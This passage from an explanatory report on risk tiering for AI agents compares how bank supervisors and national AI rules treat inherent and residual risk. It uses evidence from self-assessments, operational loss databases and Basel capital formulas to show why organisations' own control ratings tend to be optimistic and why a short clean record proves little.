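Banks may treat the new guidance as more binding than it is. The agencies say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label.

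### Two ratings for a whole bank

When American examiners assess a bank as a whole, they already give two ratings to each category of risk, such as credit or operational risk. The OCC's handbook *Large Bank Supervision* (2018, amended several times since) defines both. The quantity of risk is how much of it the bank faces, and is rated low, moderate or high. The quality of risk management is how well the bank identifies, measures, controls and monitors that risk, and is rated strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak.

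The examiner uses these two ratings to judge aggregate risk, again as low, moderate or high, and predicts whether it will rise or fall over the next twelve months. The handbook has no fixed formula for combining the ratings, so examiners weigh their relative importance case by case.

The quantity and quality ratings loosely resemble inherent risk and control effectiveness. Quantity isn't defined as the risk a bank would face without its controls, and the quality rating covers more than how well the controls work. Still, the two ratings distinguish a bank with a high quantity of operational risk and strong management from one with a moderate quantity and insufficient management, even though an examiner could reasonably rate aggregate risk as moderate at both.

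The OCC's system also has a feedback loop like the invoice agent's. Examiners rate a bank's internal controls and audit programme, then use those ratings to decide how much to rely on each. An effective audit function can help set the scope of the examiners' own work, so a mistaken rating of "strong" could lead them to check less.

The handbook limits the damage by setting a minimum level of review. Examiners must review some of internal audit's working papers in every supervisory cycle, although they can review fewer if they know the audit function well and the last review went smoothly. If serious doubts remain about the auditors or the controls, examiners should consider checking the bank's records directly, which may be justified even when the external auditor has given a clean opinion. A company could set a similar minimum for AI agents by testing a sample of transactions in every tier.

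Two ratings help only if somebody acts on them. Examiners may now be less likely to act on a poor rating for management, because the OCC (2026) told them to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

### Singapore, Britain and Canada

*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. One clear difference is scope. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the Monetary Authority of Singapore adopted guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI. The requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later.

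MAS had consulted on draft guidelines in November 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a companion industry handbook, which includes an assessment of "risk materiality" and an inventory of a firm's AI. In an earlier review of banks' practices, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), MAS described three common dimensions of materiality: impact, complexity and reliance on AI. Reliance covered both the system's autonomy and the use of human involvement to reduce risk. Banks in Singapore were therefore already combining what a system could do with the risk left after controls, much as the OCC now suggests.

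Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asks banks to tier models by materiality and complexity in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027. The guideline's example factors include a model's purpose, the size of the portfolio it covers, its complexity or autonomy, and its effect on customers. Both texts' factors mostly describe the model and its use, so adding a control usually wouldn't change the rating. Autonomy is the exception, because a bank can reduce it by adding an approver.

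If a bank gave complexity and materiality equal weight, it could rate the notes agent much closer to the invoice agent than their possible losses justify, because the notes agent uses a complex frontier model.

### Procedures for government agencies

Australian agencies use inherent risk to decide how fully to assess an AI system. In the government's AI impact assessment, staff first rate the inherent risks of a proposed use. If all of them are low, the agency can stop there with an official's approval. Otherwise it completes the full assessment, plans further controls and considers the risk that remains. Existing safeguards may let a team avoid the full assessment, because the Australian definition of inherent risk assumes that baseline controls already work, but a promise to add new ones doesn't.

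Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) begins with what an agent can do. Under its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025), a team lists the agent's capabilities, such as running code or making transactions, and identifies the risks that come with each. It then chooses controls and evaluates the remaining risk. The invoice agent's ability to pay suppliers would add payment risks that the notes agent doesn't have. The procedure produces a list of risks with matching controls, which is more useful to an engineer than a single tier. An organisation that wants a tier to decide who must approve a launch would have to add one.

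The Canadian government lets controls lower a system's risk score, but only by a limited amount. Before a federal department automates an administrative decision, it completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The answers produce a raw impact score and a separate mitigation score. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, and nothing otherwise. The result places the system in one of four impact levels, each covering about a quarter of the scale, and higher levels bring stricter requirements.

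The deduction lowers a raw score of 56% to 47.6%, which moves the system from the third level to the second. A system that starts at 70% drops to 59.5% and stays in the third level, and one that starts at 90% drops to 76.5% and stays in the highest. Mitigation can't lower a system by more than one level, and it can't lower the highest-scoring systems at all. The evidence for mitigation is weak because the department answers the questions about its own safeguards, and many of them concern whether it has consulted people or documented a process. It can therefore earn the deduction without an independent test of whether its safeguards work.

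### The European Union: class by use, then acceptable residual risk

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) separates the two ratings more clearly than most of these texts do. It bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, and serving as a safety component in certain regulated products. A system that ranks job applicants stays in the high-risk class even if the company adds a better filter or a more careful reviewer.

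Residual risk matters once a system has been classed as high-risk. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable", largely by the provider itself. Low residual risk therefore lets the provider sell the system, but the duties that come with its class still apply. The EU has a separate code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

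The Act does have an exception that depends partly on human oversight. Some systems on the list of high-risk uses are not classed as high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The exception can also apply to systems that look for patterns in earlier decisions and aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider must document its reasoning, and a system that profiles people never qualifies. The exception is narrower than what the OCC allows, but a provider that overestimates the human review could still misclassify a system.

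Classification by use also misses some kinds of harm. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and paying suppliers is not on its list of high-risk uses. The invoice agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class despite its $5 million inherent risk, even though a small lender's credit-scoring system would be included. This makes sense for a law meant to protect the public, but a company that reused the EU classes as its internal tiers would leave its own money poorly protected.

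| Rule | What sets the tier or rating | Can controls lower it? | What residual risk decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework for AI | Suggested: consequences, transfer of agency, human oversight | Yes, if the bank counts oversight | Left to the bank's own risk management |
| US model guidance (SR 26-2) | Exposure and purpose; excludes AI agents | Not through materiality | Limits on use, adjustments and further monitoring |
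| OCC ratings of whole banks | Quantity of risk and quality of management, rated separately | They can lower aggregate risk | How concerned examiners are, and what they ask the bank to fix |
| Bank practice described by MAS in 2024 | Impact, complexity and reliance on AI | Yes, where human involvement reduces reliance | Left to each bank |
| PRA and OSFI model rules | Mainly the model's importance and complexity | Mostly no; less autonomy may lower an OSFI rating | Restrictions on a model's use |
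| Australian impact assessment | Inherent risk, with baseline controls assumed | Existing controls can; planned ones cannot | Whether the agency accepts the use after the full assessment |
| GovTech agent framework | The agent's capabilities determine which risks apply | No single tier to lower | Whether the team needs more controls |
| Canadian impact assessment | Raw impact score, less any mitigation credit | Yes, by one level at most | No separate decision in the scoring |
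| EU AI Act | The system's intended use | Generally no, with narrow exceptions | Whether a high-risk system is acceptable for the market |

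## Banks' own ratings compared with outside assessments

Most of these rules leave organisations to judge their own controls, at least at first. Banks have done this for decades, and supervisors and researchers have sometimes compared banks' ratings with outside assessments, which have usually been less favourable. Much of the evidence concerns broad practices such as governance and data management, so it shows the direction of the error better than its size.

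### Twenty financial firms after the 2008 crisis

In November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed, supervisors from seven countries asked twenty of the world's largest financial firms to rate their own risk management. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) reports the results. Each firm scored its practices against 188 recommendations from recent studies of the crisis, from 1 (not aligned) to 3 (fully aligned). Averaging these scores gave each firm a rating on each of 32 topics, such as stress testing and the role of the chief risk officer.

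The firms rated themselves highly. Excluding topics that a firm skipped or considered irrelevant, there were 596 results, of which 404 (68%) were "fully aligned", 189 were "partially aligned", and 3 were "not aligned". Averaging hides some low scores, because a firm could fail on one recommendation and still be rated partially aligned on the topic. Even so, 3 is a small number for an industry in which most major firms had just needed some form of assistance.

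The supervisors reviewed the self-assessments, discussed them with the firms and interviewed fifteen of the firms at greater length. They concluded that the ratings were "too positive", but they published no scores of their own, so the size of the gap is unknown. They also didn't validate the firms' submissions or test the practices behind the ratings.

Thirteen firms considered themselves fully aligned on risk appetite, which is how much risk a firm is willing to take, and the other seven considered themselves partially aligned. But supervisors saw little evidence that boards took an active part in setting risk appetite. In several cases, firms admitted that the risks they had taken differed from the risks their boards thought they were taking.

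Some firms also gave themselves full credit for improvements that were planned or half finished, which the Wolfsberg Group's guidance rules out. The company with the invoice agent would be doing the same if it counted a fraud check that engineers expect to finish next quarter. The agent would move to a lower tier before the check could stop any payments.

Supervisors did broadly accept the order of the results, with governance near the top and risk monitoring and stress testing near the bottom. A company can use ratings like these to decide which control to repair first. But a tier also depends on how high the rating is. If every rating is too high by the same amount, some agents will end up in tiers that are too low even though the ranking is correct.

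### Ten years of ratings on risk data

The crisis also showed that many large banks couldn't quickly add up how much they stood to lose across their businesses. In January 2013, the Basel Committee published principles for fixing this, known as BCBS 239. Eleven of them apply to banks and cover governance, computer systems, and the accuracy and timeliness of risk reports. The first group of global systemically important banks, the ones whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system, had until January 2016 to comply.

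The Basel Committee has tracked banks' progress in a series of reports, starting with *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013). Banks rated themselves at first, and supervisors took over the ratings for the 2017 report. In the more recent reports, supervisors score banks on each principle from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully complied with). The figure for 2014 comes from Markets Media's *Banks' Risk Management Seen as Lagging*.

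| Date of assessment | Banks | Who rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 30 | The banks | 10 expected to miss the 2016 deadline |
| 2014 | 31 | The banks | 14 expected to miss the 2016 deadline |
| 2016 | 30 | Supervisors | 1 had fully complied by the deadline |
| 2017 | About 30 | Supervisors | 3 fully compliant |
| End of 2018 | 34 | Supervisors | None fully compliant |
| June 2022 | 31 | Supervisors | 2 fully compliant |

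The banks' forecasts were far too optimistic. In 2014, 14 of the 31 banks reported that they would miss the deadline, but by the supervisors' count only one bank met it. Supervisors were too optimistic as well. The 2017 report, based on their answers, showed 24 more banks on course to comply by the end of 2018, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication. At that date, supervisors found no bank fully compliant.

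A bank can miss a deadline and still rate itself honestly. KPMG's *BCBS Issues Bank Progress Report on Effective Risk Data Aggregation* (2014) explains that nearly half of the banks admitted in 2013 that they were materially noncompliant with the principles on data architecture, accuracy and adaptability. Those answers were fairly candid, but the Committee was more suspicious of the high ratings that banks gave their risk reports. A few banks rated their reports as fully comprehensive while admitting serious problems with the data in them. The owner of the invoice agent would make the same mistake by giving a top rating to the employee who approves payments, knowing that this employee relies on supplier records full of errors.

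KPMG also describes how banks made their self-assessments easier. Many assessed the group as a whole and left out individual business units, or covered credit and market risk but paid little attention to operational risk. Several considered only the reports that go to the board and senior managers. Very few explained what they counted as "material", and the Committee suspected that some had chosen definitions that justified a higher rating.

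The supervisors' counts of fully compliant banks make the banks' condition look worse than it is, because a bank must get the top score on all eleven principles to be fully compliant. According to the Basel Committee's 2023 report, most banks had reached at least a 3 across the principles by June 2022, which means that only minor work remained. The standard also seems to have changed between the 2017 and 2019 exercises, as the number of fully compliant banks fell from three to zero even though average ratings rose on every principle. In its 2020 report, the Basel Committee attributed the downgrades partly to deeper analysis and projects with a wider scope, and noted that some supervisors had refined their expectations.

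Old and incompatible computer systems explain much of the slow progress, and American supervisors have also criticized large banks' technology. Hsu (2024), then head of the OCC, reported in the speech *Evolving Bank Supervision* that 33% of the large banks the OCC supervises had an adverse rating for information technology in August 2024, compared with 7% of midsize and trust banks and 3% of community banks. An adverse rating is 3 or worse on a scale where 1 is best.

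These ratings cover only one part of operational risk, and supervisors keep each bank's ratings confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the bank's own assessment. Examiners often find fault with large banks' technology, but the ratings don't show whether the banks disagreed. A poor rating also doesn't mean that a bank is about to have an operational failure. In the summer of 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and other industries, but Hsu noted that it left bank operations largely unaffected. He gave part of the credit to supervisors, who had pressed banks for years to improve their systems.

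### American companies that corrected their accounts

Researchers can avoid relying on a supervisor's opinion by studying companies whose controls are known to have failed. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX 404) requires companies listed in the United States to report whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also evaluate the controls. Companies must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts unnoticed.

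Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, studied banks and other companies that had restated (corrected) their published accounts and whose original errors were linked to weak controls. They checked whether each company had reported a control weakness while its accounts were wrong. Only a minority had, and the proportion fell over time.

Rice and Weber's later paper with Biyu Wu, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), covers 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, or about 20%, had reported material weaknesses before they announced the restatement. The other 80% didn't necessarily overlook a weakness, since a company with sound controls can still make an occasional error.

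Both studies start from companies that got their accounts wrong, so they leave out all the companies that correctly reported good controls. They show how often companies failed to report a weakness, not how often a clean report is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious weakness and only 20 of them report it, while the other 900 correctly report that their controls are effective. Then 80 of the 980 clean reports, or about 8%, are wrong, even though 80% of the weaknesses went unreported.

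An organisation that tiers by residual risk would give the 80 controls the same credit as the 900, because it couldn't tell them apart from the ratings alone. Random tests of controls with good ratings would find some of the 80, but tests directed only at controls with poor ratings would find none.

Rice and Weber acknowledge that results from companies that restated their financial statements may not apply to other companies, and they suggest that future researchers look for other ways to identify unreported weaknesses.

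### How banks build and challenge their self-assessments

Internal challenge could correct optimistic ratings before anyone uses them. The best evidence on how much internal challenge banks do comes from the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), in which 60 banks rated themselves from 1 (not implemented) to 4 (fully complied with). Nobody checked the answers on site, but the Committee could compare each bank's ratings with its written comments.

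Banks' own ratings didn't always match outside assessments. Most banks claimed full compliance with the "three lines of defence", the division of work between business units, a separate risk department and auditors, but the comments showed that a few had given the risk department jobs that belonged to the business units. Many banks had not fully developed a way to check the quality of the risk department's work.

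The banks were more modest about their risk and control self-assessments (RCSAs). Fewer than half had introduced them across the bank. Some didn't assess inherent risk, controls and residual risk as separate steps, so they couldn't have seen how much a low residual rating depended on the controls. Many left out control functions such as compliance, even though other units may depend on the controls those functions run. Only a few reviewed high-risk businesses more often than the rest.

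Two thirds of the banks said they made full use of internal audit findings, which are some of the most obvious evidence against an inflated rating. At a few banks, the operational risk department couldn't see those findings directly. One bank used its records of past losses to check whether units had rated their risks or controls wrongly.

ProSight's *How Banks Are Refining RCSA Programs* summarises a later survey by the Risk Management Association (RMA), an American industry body, and the accounting firm PwC, but doesn't give the number of respondents. It reports that most institutions spend two to three months on an RCSA, and that 61% gather information by combining workshops with work done separately. Many still lack the staff or skills they need, and they want closer links between RCSAs and their other risk programmes.

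Nearly half of the respondents use risk and control self-assessments to decide which controls to test first, among other purposes. This works well if owners honestly give weak controls low ratings, so that testers check those controls first. But if an owner overrates a control, testers may check others instead, and nobody notices the mistake until something goes wrong. A bank could avoid this by choosing some tests according to inherent risk, which doesn't depend on the owner's opinion of the control.

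O'Reilly's textbook *Mastering Risk Management* calls self-assessment scores "largely subjective" and recommends challenging them with audit results, control tests, losses and near misses. It also suggests an easy check, which is to see whether managers have an open plan to spend money on improving the control. If they do, they can't believe it is already highly effective. The company could look for planned improvements on its engineers' to-do list before accepting a top rating for the invoice agent's fraud check.

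### Why ratings come out too high

The Senior Supervisors Group saw firms claim credit for unfinished work, and the Basel Committee saw banks leave out units and types of risk. Both practices helped raise the banks' own ratings, but neither group worked out by how much.

Researchers have measured two incentives more formally. Rice and Weber found that companies with a greater need for outside capital were less likely to report an existing weakness, perhaps because they had more to lose from worrying investors. The 2015 study found that, among companies that restated their accounts, penalties were more likely for those that had reported weaknesses. This held even in cases with evidence of intentional misstatement, according to a summary by the American Accounting Association. A manager who noticed this pattern could reasonably conclude that reporting a weakness is risky. Both findings are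 correlations, however, and the companies that reported weaknesses may have faced penalties because their problems were worse.

Other explanations are plausible but rest on less direct evidence. In an RCSA, the people who run a control usually rate it, and people tend to overestimate their influence over events. *Old but gold*, a chapter on RCSAs by Hampl and Sax, cites a 1975 study of this "illusion of control", in which people thought they were more likely to win a lottery if they had picked the numbers themselves. The chapter also cites optimism bias, the tendency to expect good events and discount bad ones. Psychologists have found these effects in other settings, but it's unclear how much they raise the rating a person gives to a payment check they designed.

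Owners may also mistakenly judge a control by its design instead of by how well it operates. The 2008 self-assessments fit this explanation. Under the heading "Policies", the Senior Supervisors Group's *Self-Assessment Template* (2009) asked firms to compare themselves with recommendations for clear policies on who is responsible for risk and on the independence of audit. All twenty firms rated themselves fully aligned. But two thirds said they were only partially aligned with a recommendation that they be able to estimate certain exposures within hours. A firm can show that it has a policy by pointing to a document, but it needs a working system to produce an estimate within hours. However, policies are also quicker to write than data systems are to build, so the firms may in fact have been better at policies.

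Owners who give their own controls a poor rating may also have to write an action plan, find money for repairs and explain the problem to senior managers. Under a residual-only rule, a poor rating could also put an AI agent in a higher tier, with more testing and a slower launch. But a manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to make a control look worse. A bank could test which incentive is stronger by having owners and independent testers rate the same controls and varying what happens after a low score, but none of these comparisons did this.

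### Other explanations for the gap

Banks could argue that the supervisors were too harsh. Supervisors don't pay for the improvements they ask for, but the public may blame them if a bank fails. Hsu concedes that intense criticism after a failure can make supervisors "unnecessarily cautious" and push them towards checklists. The changes in how supervisors judged risk data also suggest that a bank's rating can fall even when its controls haven't got worse.

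A stricter standard doesn't fully explain the gap, though. A firm that counts a planned control as a working one has made a mistake under any sensible standard. The restatement studies also use a fairly objective test that doesn't depend on a supervisor's view of good practice, because the companies themselves had to correct their accounts. Their sample was selected, while the supervisors' reviews covered many of the largest financial firms but relied on judgement. It would be surprising if these different weaknesses had produced errors in the same direction, so self-ratings are probably somewhat optimistic.

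It is harder to say how optimistic the banks are, because a gap in compliance ratings doesn't measure a gap in risk reduction. A bank can break a rule about documenting its data without losing money, or comply with every rule and still have a control that fails when needed. The ratings are also too coarse to convert into the percentages used to set a risk tier.

The invoice agent belongs in the low tier only if its controls are more than 98% effective. If an outside assessor lowers the controls' rating from "fully effective" to "largely effective", the company still can't tell whether they exceed 98%. To find out, it would need to know how many wrong payments the controls had let through.

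## What operational loss data say about control ratings

Researchers have used loss-event databases to link banks' losses to the quality of their controls. However, their measures of control quality nearly always came from outside the bank, whereas a residual-only rule usually relies on the organisation's own rating.

### What a loss database records

One of the largest collections of operational loss records belongs to ORX, an association through which banks share anonymised data on their losses. In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 700,000 of these losses, which 74 large banks reported between 2002 and 2017. Each record gives the amount, the region, the line of business and the type of event, such as external fraud or a processing error. It also gives the dates when the event happened, staff discovered it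 and the bank entered the loss in its accounts.

Banks report only losses of at least €20,000 to the ORX database, so it misses many small failures and every failure that happened to cost nothing. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, and without controls 500 of them would lead to wrong payments of $10,000 each. Those payments add up to its inherent risk of $5 million, but each is too small for the database. If both controls stopped working for a month, the company would lose about $417,000. A bank using the ORX threshold would record nothing unless someone realised that the payments had a common cause and reported them as one loss.

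Banks also took an average of 251 days to discover a loss and another 184 days to enter it in their accounts. Discovery took 117 days for external fraud, 254 for processing errors and 566 for improper business practices. Because of these delays, the most recent quarters always look better than they were, so Aldasoro and colleagues left the latest data out of their analysis of trends. A bank that is bad at detecting failures can also appear to have a cleaner recent record than one that finds them quickly.

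A few very large losses make up much of what banks lose to operational failures. In *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, Curti and Migueis studied 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 large American banks from 2000 to 2017, using confidential records the banks file with the Federal Reserve. The average loss per bank was $183 million a quarter, while the median was $12 million. Differences in bank size explain some of that gap, but very large losses also contribute. About 78% of the dollars lost came from failures in how banks treated clients or designed products, a category that includes the mis-selling of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis.

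The total amount a bank loses in a year may therefore depend mostly on whether it settled a big lawsuit. The number of losses is steadier, so it is usually a better sign of how well everyday controls are working.

### Control quality and losses

In *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011) studied publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 and traced most of them to a breakdown of internal control. Firms with losses tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk. Their chief executives tended to have larger bonuses and stock option holdings relative to salary.

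An earlier version of the study, *The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions* (2009), explains that the researchers modelled the number of losses at each firm in each month, including financial firms that had no losses. They suggested that young firms have fewer controls and that controls work less well in complex firms. They also compared 23 firms that had losses with 242 that hadn't, and found that fraud was less common where a larger share of the board were auditors. Board independence made no significant difference.

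Public records over-represent large losses, which are harder to hide. A 2008 draft, *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, argues that firms had little choice about what became public, because the information came overwhelmingly from third parties such as regulators, courts and customers. That reduces the bias from selective disclosure, but the records still omit smaller losses that nobody outside the firm noticed.

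The finding that most losses followed a control breakdown is also weaker evidence for control ratings than it appears. After a loss, investigators can nearly always find a control that should have stopped it. The finding doesn't show whether anyone could have identified the weak control beforehand, or how many firms had equally weak controls and no loss.

Supervisors' ratings come closer to such a test. Abdymomunov and Mihov's *Operational Risk and Risk Management Quality* (online 2017, print 2019) studied large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. It found that companies that supervisors rated better at managing risk had lower operational losses.

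In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) studied 36 large American bank holding companies from 2010 to 2018, measuring investment in AI by the share of employees with AI skills. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 24% higher operational losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median company. The extra losses came mainly from external fraud, problems with clients and system failures, and were larger at companies with weaker risk management.

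Banks might have hired AI specialists because their losses were already high. To check this, McLemore and Mihov used each company's older hiring links with universities that were strong in AI research, which made AI specialists easier to recruit later. AI investment predicted by those links still went with higher losses. The data end before banks had agents built on language models, so the 24% figure is of little use for estimating how much an invoice agent would lose. The more useful result is that similar AI investments came with larger losses at companies with weaker risk management.

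These studies support counting controls when an organisation estimates its losses. A rule based only on inherent risk would treat two banks with the same business alike, even if one had much better controls and could expect to lose less. It is less clear who can measure that difference well enough to set a tier.

### Past losses predict better than outside assessments

Curti and Migueis compared several ways of predicting how much a bank would lose in the next quarter. They began with facts such as the bank's size, profitability and capital, then added its losses over the previous year. Banks that had lost more tended to keep losing more. The next quarter's total was about 0.85% higher when the number of past losses was 1% higher, and 0.39% higher when their average size was 1% higher.

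They then tried two outside measures of risk management. One was an index that Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) had built in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* from information about how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk management. Companies that scored well in 2006, before the financial crisis, held less of the riskier mortgage debt and had fewer bad loans. But the index barely improved predictions of operational losses. A bank with a powerful chief risk officer may avoid bad mortgages and still make many payment errors.

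The other measure was the number of unresolved problems with operational risk that Federal Reserve examiners had told the bank to fix. The table shows how much of the variation in losses each model explained.

| Information used to predict next quarter's losses | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Bank characteristics only | 70.1% |
| Bank characteristics and examiners' findings | 70.5% |
| Bank characteristics and past losses | 79.6% |
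| All three | 79.8% |

Examiners' findings slightly improved the prediction of losses even when the model already included past losses. A simple count of findings may also understate what examiners know, because it gives a minor documentation gap the same weight as a serious flaw in a payment system. And a finding may lead the bank to fix the problem, preventing the losses that would have shown the examiners were right.

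Curti and Migueis think past losses predict so well because they reflect things that are hard to measure directly, including the quality of controls, the bank's culture and its appetite for risk. This explanation fits well with their finding that past losses were a poor guide to damage to buildings and equipment, which depends more on events such as storms than on internal controls.

Past losses may also reflect the kind of business a bank does. A bank that issues many credit cards will suffer card fraud every year, even with good controls. Curti and Migueis accounted for lasting differences like this by looking at changes within each bank over time. The number of past losses still predicted future losses almost as strongly, but the average size of past losses no longer did.

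A bad record can also lead to improvement. Banks that had suffered more severe system failures tended to have smaller losses from such failures afterwards, possibly because they had invested in more reliable systems. If the invoice agent's company loses money to a fraud and then fixes the weakness, the loss may make the agent look more dangerous than it now is.

### The missing test of banks' own ratings

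None of these studies uses the ratings that banks give their own controls. O'Reilly's *Risk and Control Self-Assessments* (RCSA), a textbook chapter, says RCSA results "often provide the best leading indicators" of where a bank needs to reduce risk. That is plausible, because the people who run a control may know about problems that an examiner would miss. But there doesn't seem to be a published study that tests RCSA scores against later losses.

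Outsiders would find such a study hard to do because banks keep their RCSA scores private and the ORX records don't identify the bank that suffered each loss. A bank could do it with its own data by checking whether each unit's control ratings at the start of a year helped predict its losses over the next few years, after allowing for its size, type of business and past losses. If units with better ratings lost at least as much as similar units with worse ones, the ratings would deserve little credit.

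The bank would also have to record any repairs it made after each rating. Suppose a manager gives the invoice check a poor rating, and the bank fixes the check the next month. Few losses follow, so the rating looks wrong even though it was accurate and useful. Conversely, if managers lower their ratings only after a loss, those ratings might seem to predict future losses while adding no information beyond the loss record.

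Evidence that good controls reduce losses therefore doesn't show that a bank's own rating can identify good controls.

### Basel's experiment with control scores

Regulators once let banks use information about their own controls to help set how much capital they needed. Basel II, the international capital rules published in 2004, offered three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest required 15% of a bank's gross income. The most sophisticated, the advanced measurement approach, let a bank build its own model if its supervisor approved.

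The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. The bank based this estimate on its own losses, losses at other banks and imagined disasters. It also had to consider "business environment and internal control factors", which could include RCSA scores. Better controls could therefore reduce the capital a bank had to hold.

The Basel Committee required banks to show that each control factor affected risk, document how they used it, and submit the process to independent review. Over time, banks also had to compare the results with actual losses and make corrections. In 2011 the Committee noted that banks widely used the control factors as an indirect input to the model, or to adjust its result at the end.

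Comparing control scores with actual losses was sensible for small, frequent failures. It was much less useful for the rare disasters that determined the capital requirement, because no bank had enough history to show whether a better score made a once-in-1,000-years loss smaller.

Even without control scores, a bank could change its result greatly by choosing a different method. Aldasoro and colleagues took two methods allowed under the advanced approach and applied both to the same ORX losses. The extreme yearly loss for the whole group of banks came to €57 billion under one method and €117 billion under the other.

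In December 2017 the Basel Committee replaced all three approaches to calculating operational risk capital with a single standardised one. It said this capital had proved too low to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis. Many of those losses came from misconduct or from inadequate systems and controls, which internal models had difficulty predicting. The Committee had also criticised the models for being complex and for making banks' capital requirements hard to compare. The reform removed banks' ratings of their own controls from the calculation, but the Committee was objecting to the models as a whole, not specifically to those ratings.

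### How the new formula uses losses

The new approach starts with the business indicator component (BIC), which rises with a bank's income from lending, services and trading. It is roughly a measure of the bank's size. The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. The formula combines them into an internal loss multiplier:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

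Here, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The capital requirement is the BIC times the multiplier. The multiplier is 1 when LC equals BIC, 0.83 when LC is half of BIC, and 1.24 when LC is twice BIC.

A bank with a business indicator component (BIC) of €1.47 billion and average annual losses of €49 million has a loss component (LC) of €735 million, half its BIC. It needs about €1.22 billion of capital. If its average annual losses were €196 million, it would need about €1.82 billion. Losing four times as much raises the requirement by only about 50%, so a single very large loss has a limited effect.

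The formula also limits how much a bank gains from a good record. A bank with no losses would have a multiplier of about 0.54, so it would still need more than half of the standard amount. In this respect the formula resembles a capped-credit rule, but it bases the credit on ten years of recorded losses, so a bank can't increase the credit by persuading an assessor to raise a control rating.

The formula reacts slowly when controls change. If a bank installs an excellent fraud check this year, the old losses will stay in its average for up to ten years, and if the check fails next year, the bank's capital will barely change at first. This delay may be tolerable for a large bank's capital, but an AI agent can change completely within months.

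National regulators may also ignore past losses by fixing the multiplier at 1, as the European Union, Britain and Australia have done. The multiplier is also 1 by default for banks whose business indicator is €1 billion or less. With a multiplier of 1, two banks of the same size and type need the same capital for operational risk, even if one has lost far more. Ignoring past losses is simpler and keeps requirements more stable, and a bank doesn't have to hold extra capital because of losses in a business it has since closed.

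Curti and Migueis draw the opposite conclusion from their results. They argue that because past losses help predict future ones, including past losses would probably make capital requirements reflect risk more accurately. Fixing the multiplier at 1 also removes part of a bank's incentive to prevent losses.

Some evidence suggests that capital rules can provide such an incentive. *Operational Risk Capital*, by Conlon, Huan and Ongena, compared banks that became subject to the Basel II charge with banks that didn't, since Europe adopted the charge fully and the United States only in part. Losses fell at the banks that faced the charge, by an amount that depended on which approach they used to calculate it. The researchers linked the improvement to incentives for better risk management. Rewarding control quality may therefore be worthwhile even when regulators don't trust a bank's own score.

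### Why a clean record proves little

The absence of losses is stronger evidence that a company's controls work when those controls have had more chances to fail. A company without a long loss history may mistake that absence for proof.

If a failure happens with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A company with no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit when there are no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

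For rare disasters, the limit is very loose. A bank that has gone ten years without an extreme loss has had only ten yearly trials, so the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 26% a year, far above the one in 1,000 that the advanced approach was meant to estimate.

The invoice agent pays its first 1,000 invoices in about four days. Even if all of those payments are correct, up to 0.3% of future payments could be wrong, or 300 a year. At $10,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, which would put the agent in the high tier. A clean record is weak evidence that the controls work because only about five of the 1,000 invoices would have led to a wrong payment without them. If the controls together missed 10% of wrong payments, ten times as many as the company thinks, they would still stop all five about 60% of the time.

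The low tier requires fewer than ten wrong payments a year, or fewer than one in 10,000 invoices. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would need to process about 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment, which would take nearly four months. It would also have to be sure it had found every mistake. Banks in the ORX data took more than eight months on average to discover a processing error, so a clean record after four months could mean that nobody has noticed the wrong payments yet.

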